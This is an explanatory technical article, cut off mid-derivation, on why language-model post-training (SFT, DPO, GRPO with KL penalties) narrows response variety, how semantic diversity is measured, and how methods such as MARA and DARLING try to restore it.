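# Semantic-diversity rewards and distribution-matching objectives in language-model post-training

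## What post-training optimises and how variety is measured

Semantic-diversity rewards and distribution-matching objectives are two ways to keep a language model's answers varied during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before post-training, the model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one). It can then continue almost any document in almost any manner, helpful or not. Post-training raises the probability of the responses that people or automatic checkers prefer.

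This usually makes the finished model's answers to the same question resemble one another more than the raw model's would. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, describe this as a tension between improving responses and keeping a wide range of ideas. A mode is a distinct kind of response that holds a substantial share of the probability. In the extreme case, called mode collapse, nearly all the probability is on one or a few modes, even though others are as good or nearly so. A semantic-diversity reward works against this by adding reward for responses that differ in meaning. A distribution-matching objective trains the model to reproduce a whole distribution of responses rather than find the highest-scoring one.

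### The shared objective

Post-training commonly begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts and good responses, then adjust the model to make those responses more probable. The model learns by imitation, so the variety of its responses depends a good deal on the range of the demonstrations.

The next step uses the fact that people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Developers sample pairs of responses, ask people to choose between them, and fit a reward model to the choices. The reward model is a network that assigns a number r(x, y) to response y for prompt x. Developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards. If the difference is 1, the person prefers the higher-reward response about 73% of the time. In mathematics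 and programming, a checker that tests the answer can replace the reward model.

In reinforcement learning the model writes responses, receives scores for them, and shifts its probabilities accordingly. In this role researchers call it the policy, π: a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard objective as

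maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward over prompts and the policy's responses. In the second, π_ref is the reference model, a fixed copy of the model from before this stage of training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are improbable under the reference model. Averaging over the policy's samples makes this the reverse KL; the forward KL averages over samples from the distribution that the policy is supposed to match. The coefficient β sets the strength of this penalty. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, preserves diversity, and prevents collapse onto single high-reward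 answers. Later work disputes the claim about diversity.

The objective has an exact solution. If training succeeded perfectly, the policy would become

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

This is the objective's target distribution. It multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by a factor exponential in its reward, then divides by the partition function Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so even estimating it takes a lot of computation.

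Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) gets around Z(x) by rearranging the formula. Solved for the reward, it reads r = β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and in that difference Z(x) cancels. What remains is a loss on pairs, with y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one:

−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

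where σ is the logistic function. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with more force when the policy currently ranks the two wrongly. DPO therefore has the same target as reward-based training in principle, but it learns from a fixed collection of pairs and needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh samples during training.

### How GRPO turns a group into an update

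Many of the methods that reward diversity modify Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy samples a group of G responses, or rollouts, and a reward model or checker scores them. Each rollout then receives an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

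Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. Training raises the probability of those tokens if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability too far from its value at sampling time. The loss also includes the KL penalty. PPO, the older algorithm, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group's average reward. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 rollouts per question and set β to 0.04. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that groups are large because a rollout's advantage depends entirely on how its reward compares with those of the other rollouts for the same prompt.

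Suppose four rollouts answer a geometry problem and a checker awards 1, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct rollout has an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. If two of the correct rollouts give the same algebraic argument and the third uses a quite different construction, all three still get +0.58, because rollouts affect one another's advantages only through their scores. If all four had been correct, every advantage would have been zero, whatever methods they used. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the usefulness of the estimate depends on group size and the diversity of rewards. Reward diversity is separate from response diversity, for which ordinary GRPO has no term.

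The name "GRPO" also covers different objectives, so two papers that report it as a baseline may not be using the same one. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omits the KL penalty (β = 0), so the target distribution above no longer applies and only the reward distinguishes one policy from another at the optimum. The original loss divides by the length of each response. The Dr. GRPO variant corrects a bias that can favour longer responses, while Li and colleagues average over all tokens in the group and drop the division by the standard deviation.

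### Wording, content and character

Responses can differ in wording, in content or in character. Take a user who writes that a friend has asked to borrow a month's rent and wants advice, and four invented responses:

- Lend it only if you could live without the money.
- Never hand over more than you can afford to lose.
- Would losing this sum hurt? Then say no.
- Say yes provided that non-repayment wouldn't trouble you.

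The four responses each begin with a different word. If the policy gives each opening a probability of one quarter, its uncertainty at that point, measured by the entropy −Σ p log₂ p, is 2 bits, the maximum for four options. Token entropy is the average of this entropy over all positions in a response. Later choices can be just as open. For example, after "Lend it only if you could", the words "live", "manage", "cope" and "do" might be about equally likely. Token entropy would then be high throughout, even though a user who asked four times would get the same advice each time.

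Responses differ in content when they recommend different things, such as paying the landlord directly, lending half, or refusing and helping the friend apply for a hardship grant. Semantic diversity is this variety in meaning, regardless of wording.

A character is a pattern of values, manner and judgement that holds together across different prompts and turns, so one answer cannot establish it. A generous reply about the rent might come from a consistently generous adviser, or from a policy that is generous here and arbitrarily stingy on the next question. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, draw a related distinction between distributional diversity, meaning statistical spread, and representational diversity, meaning the presence of different perspectives. They point out that a model could lose viewpoints while keeping a wide spread,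 or look collapsed while keeping the stances that matter most. Character also requires the perspectives to cohere from one question to the next.

### Counting words and counting meanings

The measure that requires the least computation counts distinct n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. The score is the number of different n-grams in a set of responses divided by the total number. The four rent answers contain 32 pairs of adjacent words, all different, so they score the maximum of 1.0 on pairs. The score does not measure meaning, and it is affected by length because longer texts repeat more n-grams by chance. Karouzos and colleagues adjust for length by dividing the number of different n-grams by the number expected from the same quantity of random draws from the vocabulary.

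Counting meanings requires a rule for when two responses are the same. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) built *NoveltyBench*, a benchmark of prompts with many acceptable answers. They treat two responses as different only if a user who has seen one would likely benefit from seeing the other. A story retold with the same plot and new names counts as the same story. They labelled 1,100 pairs of responses, trained a classifier on 1,000 of them, and found that it agreed with the human labels on 79% of the rest. To measure variety, they draw ten responses at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered, and use the classifier to compare each in turn with a random member of every group of equivalent responses found so far. The response joins the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. The number of groups among k responses is called distinct_k, so this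 procedure gives distinct_10.

With a correct classifier, the rent answers score 1. The contrast with n-grams also appears in trained models. When Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO, its average count of distinct meanings on this benchmark fell from 5.28 to 2.08, while the share of distinct four-token sequences fell only from 93.9% to 92.8%. In the Olmo 3 models that Karouzos and colleagues studied, lexical and semantic measures moved in opposite directions on story writing.

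The count relies on a classifier that is wrong about one pair in five, so it can split one meaning into two or merge two into one. Because each comparison uses one random member of a group, the result can also depend on the order of the responses. The count ignores frequency; nine copies of one answer and a single alternative score 2, the same as an even split between two answers. Zhang and colleagues deliberately exclude differences in style, tone and length because they consider them of little use to the user. That is sensible for travel recommendations, but manner is part of a character, and a blunt and a gentle version of the same advice count as one answer.

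The benchmark also reports a utility score, which combines novelty with quality. A reward model rates each response, and repeats count for zero. Each response is weighted 0.8 times as much as the one before, to represent a user who may stop asking.

### Distances, the Vendi score and contradictions

Other measures replace the yes-or-no judgement with a degree of similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network assigns to a text, so that texts it treats as similar get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Mean embedding distance is one minus the average cosine over all pairs:

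D = 1 − [2 / (n(n−1))] · Σ cos(e_i, e_j), summed over pairs i < j

The Vendi score, from Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrows from ecology, where the exponential of the entropy of a population serves as an effective number of species. Put the similarities of n responses into an n × n table, with ones on the diagonal, and divide every entry by n. The eigenvalues λ of that table add up to one and describe, roughly, how much of the set lies along each independent direction of difference. The score is

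VS = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

and its value is the effective number of dissimilar responses. Identical responses give 1, and n wholly dissimilar ones give n.

Mean distance and the Vendi score can rank two sets of answers in opposite orders, even when both use the same similarities. For example, a repetitive set of four answers to the rent question might contain "lend it, with a written date for repayment" and "refuse, and help her find a grant" twice each, word for word. The cosine between these two answers is assumed to be 0 for simplicity. A varied set might contain four different suggestions, each with a cosine of 0.4 to every other. In the repetitive set, four of the six pairs have distance 1 and two have distance 0, so the mean is 0.67. In the varied set, every pair has distance 0.6, so mean distance ranks the repetitive set higher. The Vendi score is 2.0 for the repetitive set and about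 3.3 for the varied one, so it ranks the varied set higher, as would a user who wanted options.

In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested how well 21 such measures ranked datasets that differed in the number of categories, how evenly items were spread among them, or how far apart the categories were. They advise against using mean distance, which did worse than several alternatives, including the Vendi score. On Wikipedia sentences, the Vendi score's average rank correlation with the true ordering was 0.77, compared with 0.88 for the best measure, an entropy computed over a graph of the embeddings. These tests used 10,000 single sentences at a time, not ten or sixteen full responses to one prompt, so they are a reason to be cautious about published mean distances but don't show which ones are misleading.

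The choice of embedding may matter more than the formula. Su and colleagues found that an embedding built to capture style could not detect semantic diversity at all, and that the performance of mean distance varied with the semantic embedding used. The Vendi score also depends on the embedding, so agreement between the two measures is not independent confirmation when both use the same one.

Unlike the count of meanings, the Vendi score depends on how often each answer appears. Nine copies of one answer and one completely dissimilar answer score 1.38, while an even split between the two scores 2. Whether this is desirable depends on whether the rare answer matters. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) generalises the measure by adding a parameter q, which equals 1 in the original score. Lower values of q give rare items more weight, so at q = 0.1 the nine-to-one set scores about 1.9.

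Embeddings may place "lend it" and "don't lend it" close together because they share a subject. A contradiction score addresses this with an inference classifier, a network that estimates whether one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Karouzos and colleagues define the similarity of a pair of responses as the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction, averaged over both orders, and the diversity score as one minus the mean similarity. A score of 0 means that the responses entail one another, 1 that they are neutral, and anything higher that contradictions outweigh entailments. On this scale, "pay the landlord directly" and "help her find a grant" score about 1, lower than a flat yes and a flat no, although a user might learn more from the first pair. The classifiers were trained on single sentences, so longer responses have to be compared one sentence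 at a time, with sentences paired by position. Karouzos and colleagues also could not tell whether the contradictions behind a high score came from different stances or from incoherence.

### Pass@k, and a limit common to all of these

Where answers are right or wrong, researchers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Given n samples of which c are correct, the usual estimate is the share of all possible selections of k that include a correct one:

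pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Li and colleagues use pass@k as their measure of diversity in mathematics, and there is some logic to it, because a policy that always returns the same wrong answer gains nothing from more attempts. But pass@k measures coverage of correct answers. A policy that knows one proof and a policy that knows five both score 1 at every k if they never fail. A policy that is right one time in five, independently on each attempt, reaches 97% at k = 16, and that figure would be the same whether its correct answers were all alike or all different.

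Researchers normally compute all of these measures on the responses to one prompt and then average over prompts. Suppose one policy picks a cautious or a generous adviser at the start of each conversation and keeps to it, while another picks again at every turn. Both produce the same mixture of answers to any single question asked on its own, so they get the same score on every measure above. Only the first policy has characters in the sense defined here, and a study would have to follow its judgement through several questions in one conversation to find them.

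## Why standard post-training narrows what a model says

Li and colleagues found that GRPO more than halved the number of distinct answers a model gave. One possible reason is that the objective has a narrow optimum, in which case even perfect training would reduce variety. Training may also miss the optimum, because the policy learns from a handful of samples at a time and can lose an answer that the optimum would keep. Or the model may have narrowed earlier, from imitating examples during supervised fine-tuning.

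### What a perfectly trained policy would do

The effect of the objective follows from a short derivation. For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · E[log π(y) − log π_ref(y)]

with both averages taken over the policy's own responses. Putting everything under one average gives

J(π) = −β · E[ log π(y) − log( π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) ]

Dividing the product inside the last logarithm by the partition function Z turns it into the target π\*, and the objective becomes

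J(π) = −β · KL(π ‖ π\*) + β log Z

Z does not depend on the policy. The KL term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so J is highest there. π\* reweights the reference model by exp(r/β), which is called exponential tilting.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, by the last equation, raising J is the same as reducing the reverse KL between the policy and π\*. Ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is therefore already a kind of distribution matching, although developers set the target distribution only indirectly, by choosing the reward, reference model and β.

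Z cancels when two responses are compared:

log[π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂)] = log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

Suppose the reference model answers the question about the friend's rent with "lend it, with a written date for repayment" nine times as often as with "refuse, and help her find a grant", and both answers earn the same reward. The last term is then zero, so the ratio stays 9:1 at every β. The rarer answer can still become more common, because training moves probability from bad answers to good ones. For example, suppose the reference model gives these two answers probabilities of 45% and 5%, and the other 50% goes to bad answers. If the good answers earn a reward of 1 and the bad ones 0, then at β = 0.1 the target gives the two good answers 90% and 10%, which is still 9:1.

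Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability, but one has a reward 0.5 higher. With β = 0.1, the higher-reward answer becomes exp(5), or about 148, times as likely as the other. If these were the only two answers, the lower-reward one would keep 0.7% of the probability, and ten samples would include it about 6% of the time. Yet under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 0.5 means that 62% of people prefer the higher-reward answer and 38% prefer the other. The policy would almost always give the answer that a moderate majority of raters prefer, and would reproduce the 62:38 split only at β = 1.

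The ratio grows much larger as β shrinks. At β = 0.04, the value *DeepSeekMath* used, the same gap produces a ratio of about 270,000. GX-Chen and colleagues give an example with β = 0.001, a setting they describe as common, where a gap of only 0.1 produces a ratio above 10⁴³.

When both rewards and reference probabilities differ, β determines which answer dominates. In one of their simulations the first answer has a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model, and the second has a reward of 1.0 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula gives these ratios:

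| β | More probable answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | first (lower reward) | 4.1 : 1 |
| 0.15 | first (lower reward) | 1.3 : 1 |
| 0.132 | neither | 1 : 1 |
| 0.1 | second (higher reward) | 1.8 : 1 |
| 0.01 | second (higher reward) | about 10¹⁰ : 1 |

Both answers stay common only within a certain range of β, and another pair of answers would have a different range. Raising β overall does not solve the problem, because it also makes poor answers more likely again.

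Some developers add a separate bonus for the policy's entropy, with weight η. The target then becomes proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) · exp(r(y)/(β+η)). If η equals β, a 9:1 ratio under π_ref between two equally rewarded answers shrinks to 3:1. But the bonus applies to individual responses, so it evens out probabilities between different wordings as readily as between different meanings.

### Is a narrow target the same as collapse?

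*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (ICLR 2026), the final version of the argument, concludes that the objective itself causes collapse in common settings, whatever algorithm optimises it. These settings are chiefly a small KL penalty weight β or equal rewards for all correct answers.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but reaches the apparently opposite conclusion that KL regularisation prevents mode collapse. It argues that exp(r/β) is never zero, so every response the reference model could produce keeps some probability. Both results are correct because they use different definitions of collapse. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward responses have high probability. Their definition is more useful to users, since an answer with a probability of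 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice.

Their argument is stronger for unequal rewards than for equal ones. The objective creates the imbalance when rewards are unequal and β is small, but when rewards are equal it only preserves an imbalance already in the reference model. If the reference model split its probability evenly among the correct answers, the target would be even too. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to a different part of the objective, the maximisation of expected reward, which the KL penalty only opposes.

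Swapping the direction of the penalty changes less than one might expect. Suppose the penalty is the forward KL, which averages over the reference model's samples. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is then

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. For two equally rewarded answers the denominators are the same, so 9:1 again stays 9:1. For unequal rewards the effect is milder. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers with rewards of 1 and 0.5, then at β = 0.1 the better one becomes about 10 times as likely, compared with 148 times under the reverse KL. At β = 0.001 the ratio is about 1,000, which is still narrow for most purposes, although the reverse KL would give a number with more than 200 digits.

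Forward KL is known for covering every mode when a distribution is fitted to a fixed target. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient of an objective with a forward-KL penalty is not, in general, a forward-KL gradient towards any fixed target, so this reputation does not necessarily carry over. They also cite work suggesting that GRPO implementations may have estimated the forward KL by accident, so a published method's label may not match what it optimised.

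### MARA: changing the target through the reward

If the reward and the reference model together set the target, then adjusting the reward can produce a better one. GX-Chen and colleagues call their adjustment Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). For each batch of sampled responses it works as follows:

1. Choose a threshold τ above which a response counts as good. Where the range of rewards is known, τ can be a constant. Otherwise it can be an upper percentile of the rewards in the batch.
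2. Among the good responses, find the one with the highest probability under the reference model. This is the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of every good response y with r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)). Leave all other rewards alone.
4. Train as usual on the new rewards.

A good response to which the reference model assigns low probability thus receives a bonus exactly large enough to cancel that low probability. Putting the new reward into the formula for the target gives every good response the same weight, π_ref(z) · exp(r(z)/β). In the 9:1 case, the reward of the rarer answer rises from 1 to 1.22 with β = 0.1, but only to 1.0022 with β = 0.001.

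Bonuses this small may not work as intended inside GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four rollouts are all correct and one carries a bonus of 0.0022, that rollout's advantage is +1.73, the same as if the other three had been wrong. As a result, the strength of the bonus relative to the KL penalty no longer matches the derivation.

MARA takes little compute because it needs no classifier or embedding to judge whether two responses differ. As a result, it equalises the probabilities of individual responses without grouping them into modes, and a meaning that can be expressed in more ways gets more total probability. If "lend it, with a written date" has 1,000 acceptable wordings and "help her find a grant" has 100, the target gives the first piece of advice ten times the probability of the second.

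A second risk is that MARA would give the same target probability to a fluent response and a strange one that a learned reward model overrates. GX-Chen and colleagues note that, with a reverse-KL penalty, MARA is equivalent to replacing a response's reference probability with the anchor's, which in effect relaxes the KL penalty for high-reward responses. Rafailov and colleagues justified that penalty as a way to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate. *SAGE* (2026) also leaves the reward unchanged and uses a guide function to reshape the reference distribution inside the KL term. It reports better pass@1 and pass@k in mathematics.

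GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on three kinds of task. In the simplest, they asked Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Either number in the right format earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They trained the model with several values of β and several random seeds. All but one of the runs with the ordinary objective ended up producing only one of the two numbers, while many runs with MARA produced both almost equally often, with no loss of correctness.

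The second task had no right answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 English prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, using five rollouts per prompt and a learned reward model. They added MARA to RLOO, which resembles GRPO but compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation. After training, they drew ten responses to each of the curated NoveltyBench prompts and scored them with a different reward model.

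| Policy | Training reward | Held-out reward | Distinct answers in ten | Mean embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.94 | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The project page for *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) describes MARA as improving diversity "with no loss in quality". The held-out rewards support the claim about quality and give some reassurance about overrated responses, but the evidence on diversity is weaker. The standard error on the number of distinct answers is about 0.25, roughly the size of the reverse-KL version's lead over RLOO. The forward-KL version's lead is more convincing. Neither version restored mean embedding distance. There was also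 little collapse to repair, since GRPO had lowered the number of distinct answers only from 4.01 to 3.96.

In the third task, a chemical language model proposed drug molecules, which simulations scored for binding strength and ease of synthesis. MARA was compared with REINVENT, an established reinforcement-learning method for molecules, and each method could use 10,000 evaluations. In one of the two settings, MARA found an average of 6,834 unique molecules above the lower quality threshold, compared with 6,569 for REINVENT. But it scored lower on a count of structurally separate clusters, with 59 (standard deviation 8) to REINVENT's 67. Because MARA equalises individual items, one would not expect more unique molecules to mean more kinds of molecule. MARA's lead in unique molecules was also sensitive to tuning. At the higher threshold in the harder setting, changing one REINVENT parameter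 put REINVENT ahead, 1,488 to 1,404, though both figures varied widely between runs.

### When training misses the optimum

The theory that motivated the experiment with 1 and 2 doesn't fully explain its results. Both numbers earned the same reward, so the optimal policy should have kept the original model's ratio, which favoured 1. Most of the collapsed runs ended on 1, but some ended on 2, which can't be optimal when the original model favours 1. By contrast, in a simulation with 100 possible outputs, the trained policy reproduced the reference distribution's 15:1 ratio between two equally rewarded answers. Something in the language model's training must have moved it past the optimum.

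One mechanism operates even when there is no sampling noise. Take a policy in which each answer has its own adjustable score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The gradient of expected reward changes the score of answer y in proportion to

π(y) · (r(y) − average reward)

In the earlier example, the policy gives two good answers 45% and 5% and bad answers 50%, so the average reward is 0.5. The update raises the common good answer's score in proportion to 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.225 and the rare one's in proportion to 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. Both have the same advantage, but the common one is sampled nine times as often, so its score rises nine times as fast and the ratio of their probabilities grows. If these updates continue until 90% of the answers are good, the ratio goes from 9:1 to about 25:1. A KL penalty would eventually bring it back to 9:1, but the penalty's pull is proportional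 to β, and when β is small, training may stop long before then.

Which answers get reinforced also depends on chance, because each group of rollouts is a finite sample. An answer with a probability of 2% will be missing from about 90% of groups of five rollouts. Each time training reinforces the answers that are present, the missing one loses a little probability and becomes less likely to appear in the next group. *Anchored Policy Optimization* describes an irreversible contraction in which training concentrates probability on successful answers until valid alternatives are no longer sampled. It also argues that the KL penalty is a poor remedy, because matching the reference model's entire distribution conflicts with the concentration that correctness requires.

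The baseline an algorithm compares rewards against can also narrow what a model says. The essay *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* gives the example of a policy that completes "We had a" with "wedding" (reward 1) or "party" (reward 0.5). The policy starts at 50:50 with an estimated value of 0, and after each sample the estimate changes to the latest reward. A first "wedding" beats the estimate by 1, which raises its probability to 73%. A "party" then falls 0.5 short of the new estimate, which raises the probability of "wedding" to 82%. The estimate drops to 0.5, so the next "wedding" beats it again and its probability rises to 88%. As this repeats, the probability of "wedding" keeps rising toward 100%.

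The example mixes two effects. With no KL penalty, always saying "wedding" is the optimal policy, so the drift is towards the optimum. If both words received a reward of 1, the policy would still narrow by chance, because the value estimate would settle after one sample and leave the policy at 73:27 in favour of whichever word came first. A commenter on the essay argued that a lack of exploration, not the oscillating value estimate, causes mode collapse.

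The essay proposes comparing each reward with the estimated value of the chosen action, which makes "wedding" settle at about 62%. In the essay's test on a very small transformer playing the prisoner's dilemma, the policy stayed mixed, but results varied between trials and the policy sometimes seemed to drift towards random play. The essay's main author later wrote that evidence had made him think reinforcement learning from human feedback was less responsible for mode collapse than he had assumed.

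### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

The best evidence on which stage is responsible comes from Karouzos and colleagues. They used Olmo 3, an open family of models whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training, and compared 13 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters. All descend from the same base model, by three routes:

- **Think** learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. It then went through DPO and a variant of GRPO without a KL penalty.
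- **Instruct** started from the Think model after supervised fine-tuning. It had a second round of supervised training on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, without the reasoning traces, followed by its own DPO and reinforcement learning.
- **RL-Zero** skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO. It consists of six models that had reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model.

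The comparison covered 15 tasks, including summarisation, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions of value. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each prompt, removed any reasoning before the answer, and measured how much the answers varied. The table shows the change in mean embedding distance at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's value.

| Route | Supervised | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
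|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety came while it was learning to imitate its two teachers, and reinforcement learning restored a little. Because Instruct started from the narrowed Think model, its supervised stage raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base model's level. Supervised data can evidently widen a model as well as narrow it. DPO then removed much of that gain. Reinforcement learning also had some large effects on single tasks that the averages don't show. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, it reduced Instruct's variety by another 37% of the base model's level.

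The lost diversity was mostly in meaning. The average Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective answers out of 16 to about 1.8. On story prompts, Think's mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while its length-adjusted count of distinct n-grams rose from 0.23 to 0.80. On GSM8K, however, that count fell from 0.45 to 0.32. Among Think's steepest losses in semantic diversity was a 78% drop on PRISM, a set of conversations about contested topics.

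Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether reasoning before answering caused the loss of variety. They suppressed the reasoning by starting Think's response with an empty reasoning section, and concluded that this never restored variety. That conclusion is too strong. Their results support it for mathematics and code, but not for summarisation, where mean distance on Reddit posts rose from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. It also rose substantially on two sets of news articles. The quality of the summaries fell sharply at the same time, so the added variety may come from bad summaries.

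Post-training is partly meant to remove bad answers, which can itself reduce variety. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety on six tasks with checkable answers, first among all responses and then among correct ones only. They calculated that 83% of the loss in variety persisted among correct answers for following formatting instructions, 57–64% for mathematics, 38% for one set of programming problems (MBPP) and under 10% for another (HumanEval).

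These shares are rough. Subtracting the published average distances for Think gives about 70% on GSM8K and 65% on MBPP. The correct-only measure also requires at least two correct answers to a prompt, so the base model's average comes from problems it could already solve. Even so, the narrowing among correct answers makes majority voting less useful. Taking a majority vote over 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points, to about 80%. It raised Think's accuracy by only 0.4 points from 93%, partly because there was little room to improve and partly because Think's answers were almost all alike.

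Most of the RL-Zero models had changed little, so their 93% doesn't prove that reinforcement learning is harmless. Their accuracy on GSM8K was between 50% and 61%, compared with 56% for the base model, and judges preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. One coding variant did improve, from solving 1.6% of HumanEval problems on the first attempt to 66.5%. The mean distance among all its responses was slightly higher than the base model's (0.439 compared with 0.411), but the mean distance among its correct programs was lower (0.071 compared with 0.123). The base model had few correct programs to compare, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but this is the pattern one would expect if reinforcement learning narrows a model in the areas where the model learns something.

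The comparison is also observational. The supervised stages of Think and Instruct differed in starting model, number of teachers and presence of reasoning traces, so the comparison cannot show how much each contributed to the collapse, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to the composition of the training data. They also note that both routes ended at a similar level, so broader data may delay the loss without preventing it.

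The order of the training stages matters for methods that operate during reinforcement learning, because the reference model is usually the checkpoint from supervised fine-tuning or DPO. If imitation has already shifted the ratio between two good answers from 9:1 to 99:1, exponential tilting with equal rewards keeps it at 99:1. About 8% of groups of eight rollouts will then include the rarer answer. In the rest, neither MARA nor a bonus for unusual answers has an example of it to reinforce.

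## Rewards for responses that differ in meaning

MARA equalises the probabilities of individual responses rather than meanings, so it still favours advice that can be worded in more ways. A semantic-diversity reward avoids this by comparing the meanings of the responses in a group and giving more reward to responses whose meaning few others share. To compare meanings during training, DARLING uses a classifier that labels pairs of responses as equivalent or different, while DQO uses the geometry of the responses' embeddings.

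### How DARLING scores a group

DARLING is short for Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning, the method that Li and colleagues introduced. It changes the reward inside GRPO, and for each prompt it works as follows:

1. The policy samples a group of n responses. Li and colleagues used eight.
2. A classifier compares the responses in pairs, and those it labels equivalent go into the same cluster.
3. Each response gets a diversity score, which is the share of the other n − 1 responses that belong to different clusters.
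4. A reward model or checker scores the response's quality, and the method multiplies quality by diversity. (Adding the two is also possible, but they come on different scales.)
5. The policy is updated as in GRPO, with the product as the reward. The advantage is the product minus the group's average, without division by the standard deviation.

A response of quality r in a cluster of m responses therefore receives r · (n − m)/(n − 1).

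Suppose eight answers to the question about the friend's rent fall into three clusters. The reward model scores the quality of answers in the first two clusters at 0.8 and in the third at 0.6.

| Advice | Responses | Quality | Diversity | Reward | Advantage | Advantage from quality alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lend it, with a written date | 5 | 0.8 | 3/7 | 0.343 | −0.118 | +0.025 |
| Refuse, and help her find a grant | 2 | 0.8 | 6/7 | 0.686 | +0.225 | +0.025 |
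| Pay the landlord directly | 1 | 0.6 | 7/7 | 0.600 | +0.139 | −0.175 |

Training on quality alone would make the third kind of advice rarer. DARLING makes it more common and lowers the probability of the most frequent advice, even though no other advice has higher quality. As long as the classifier recognises paraphrases, wording doesn't affect the diversity score, so five ways of saying "lend it" count as one cluster.

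If all eight responses mean the same thing, each has a diversity of zero and therefore a reward of zero. The policy then learns nothing about quality from the group, even if some responses are much better than others. This matters most for questions with one sensible answer.

The method also depends on a classifier that makes many mistakes. Li and colleagues' classifier for open-ended prompts agreed with human labels on 78% of test pairs. At that rate, it would mislabel about six of the 28 pairs in a group of eight responses. It compares the two responses without the prompt, which makes it harder to tell whether a difference matters to the person who asked. GPT-4o and o1-mini, which Li and colleagues prompted to do the same job, agreed with human labels less often.

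### Where the shares settle

GRPO keeps raising the probability of whatever scores above average, while under DARLING a cluster's reward falls as the cluster grows. One can work out where this leads in a simplified case, a step beyond what Li and colleagues derive. Assume that groups are large, that there is no KL penalty and that every response in cluster c has the same positive quality q_c. If the cluster holds a share p_c of the policy's probability, its responses differ from a fraction 1 − p_c of the others, so each receives

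q_c · (1 − p_c)

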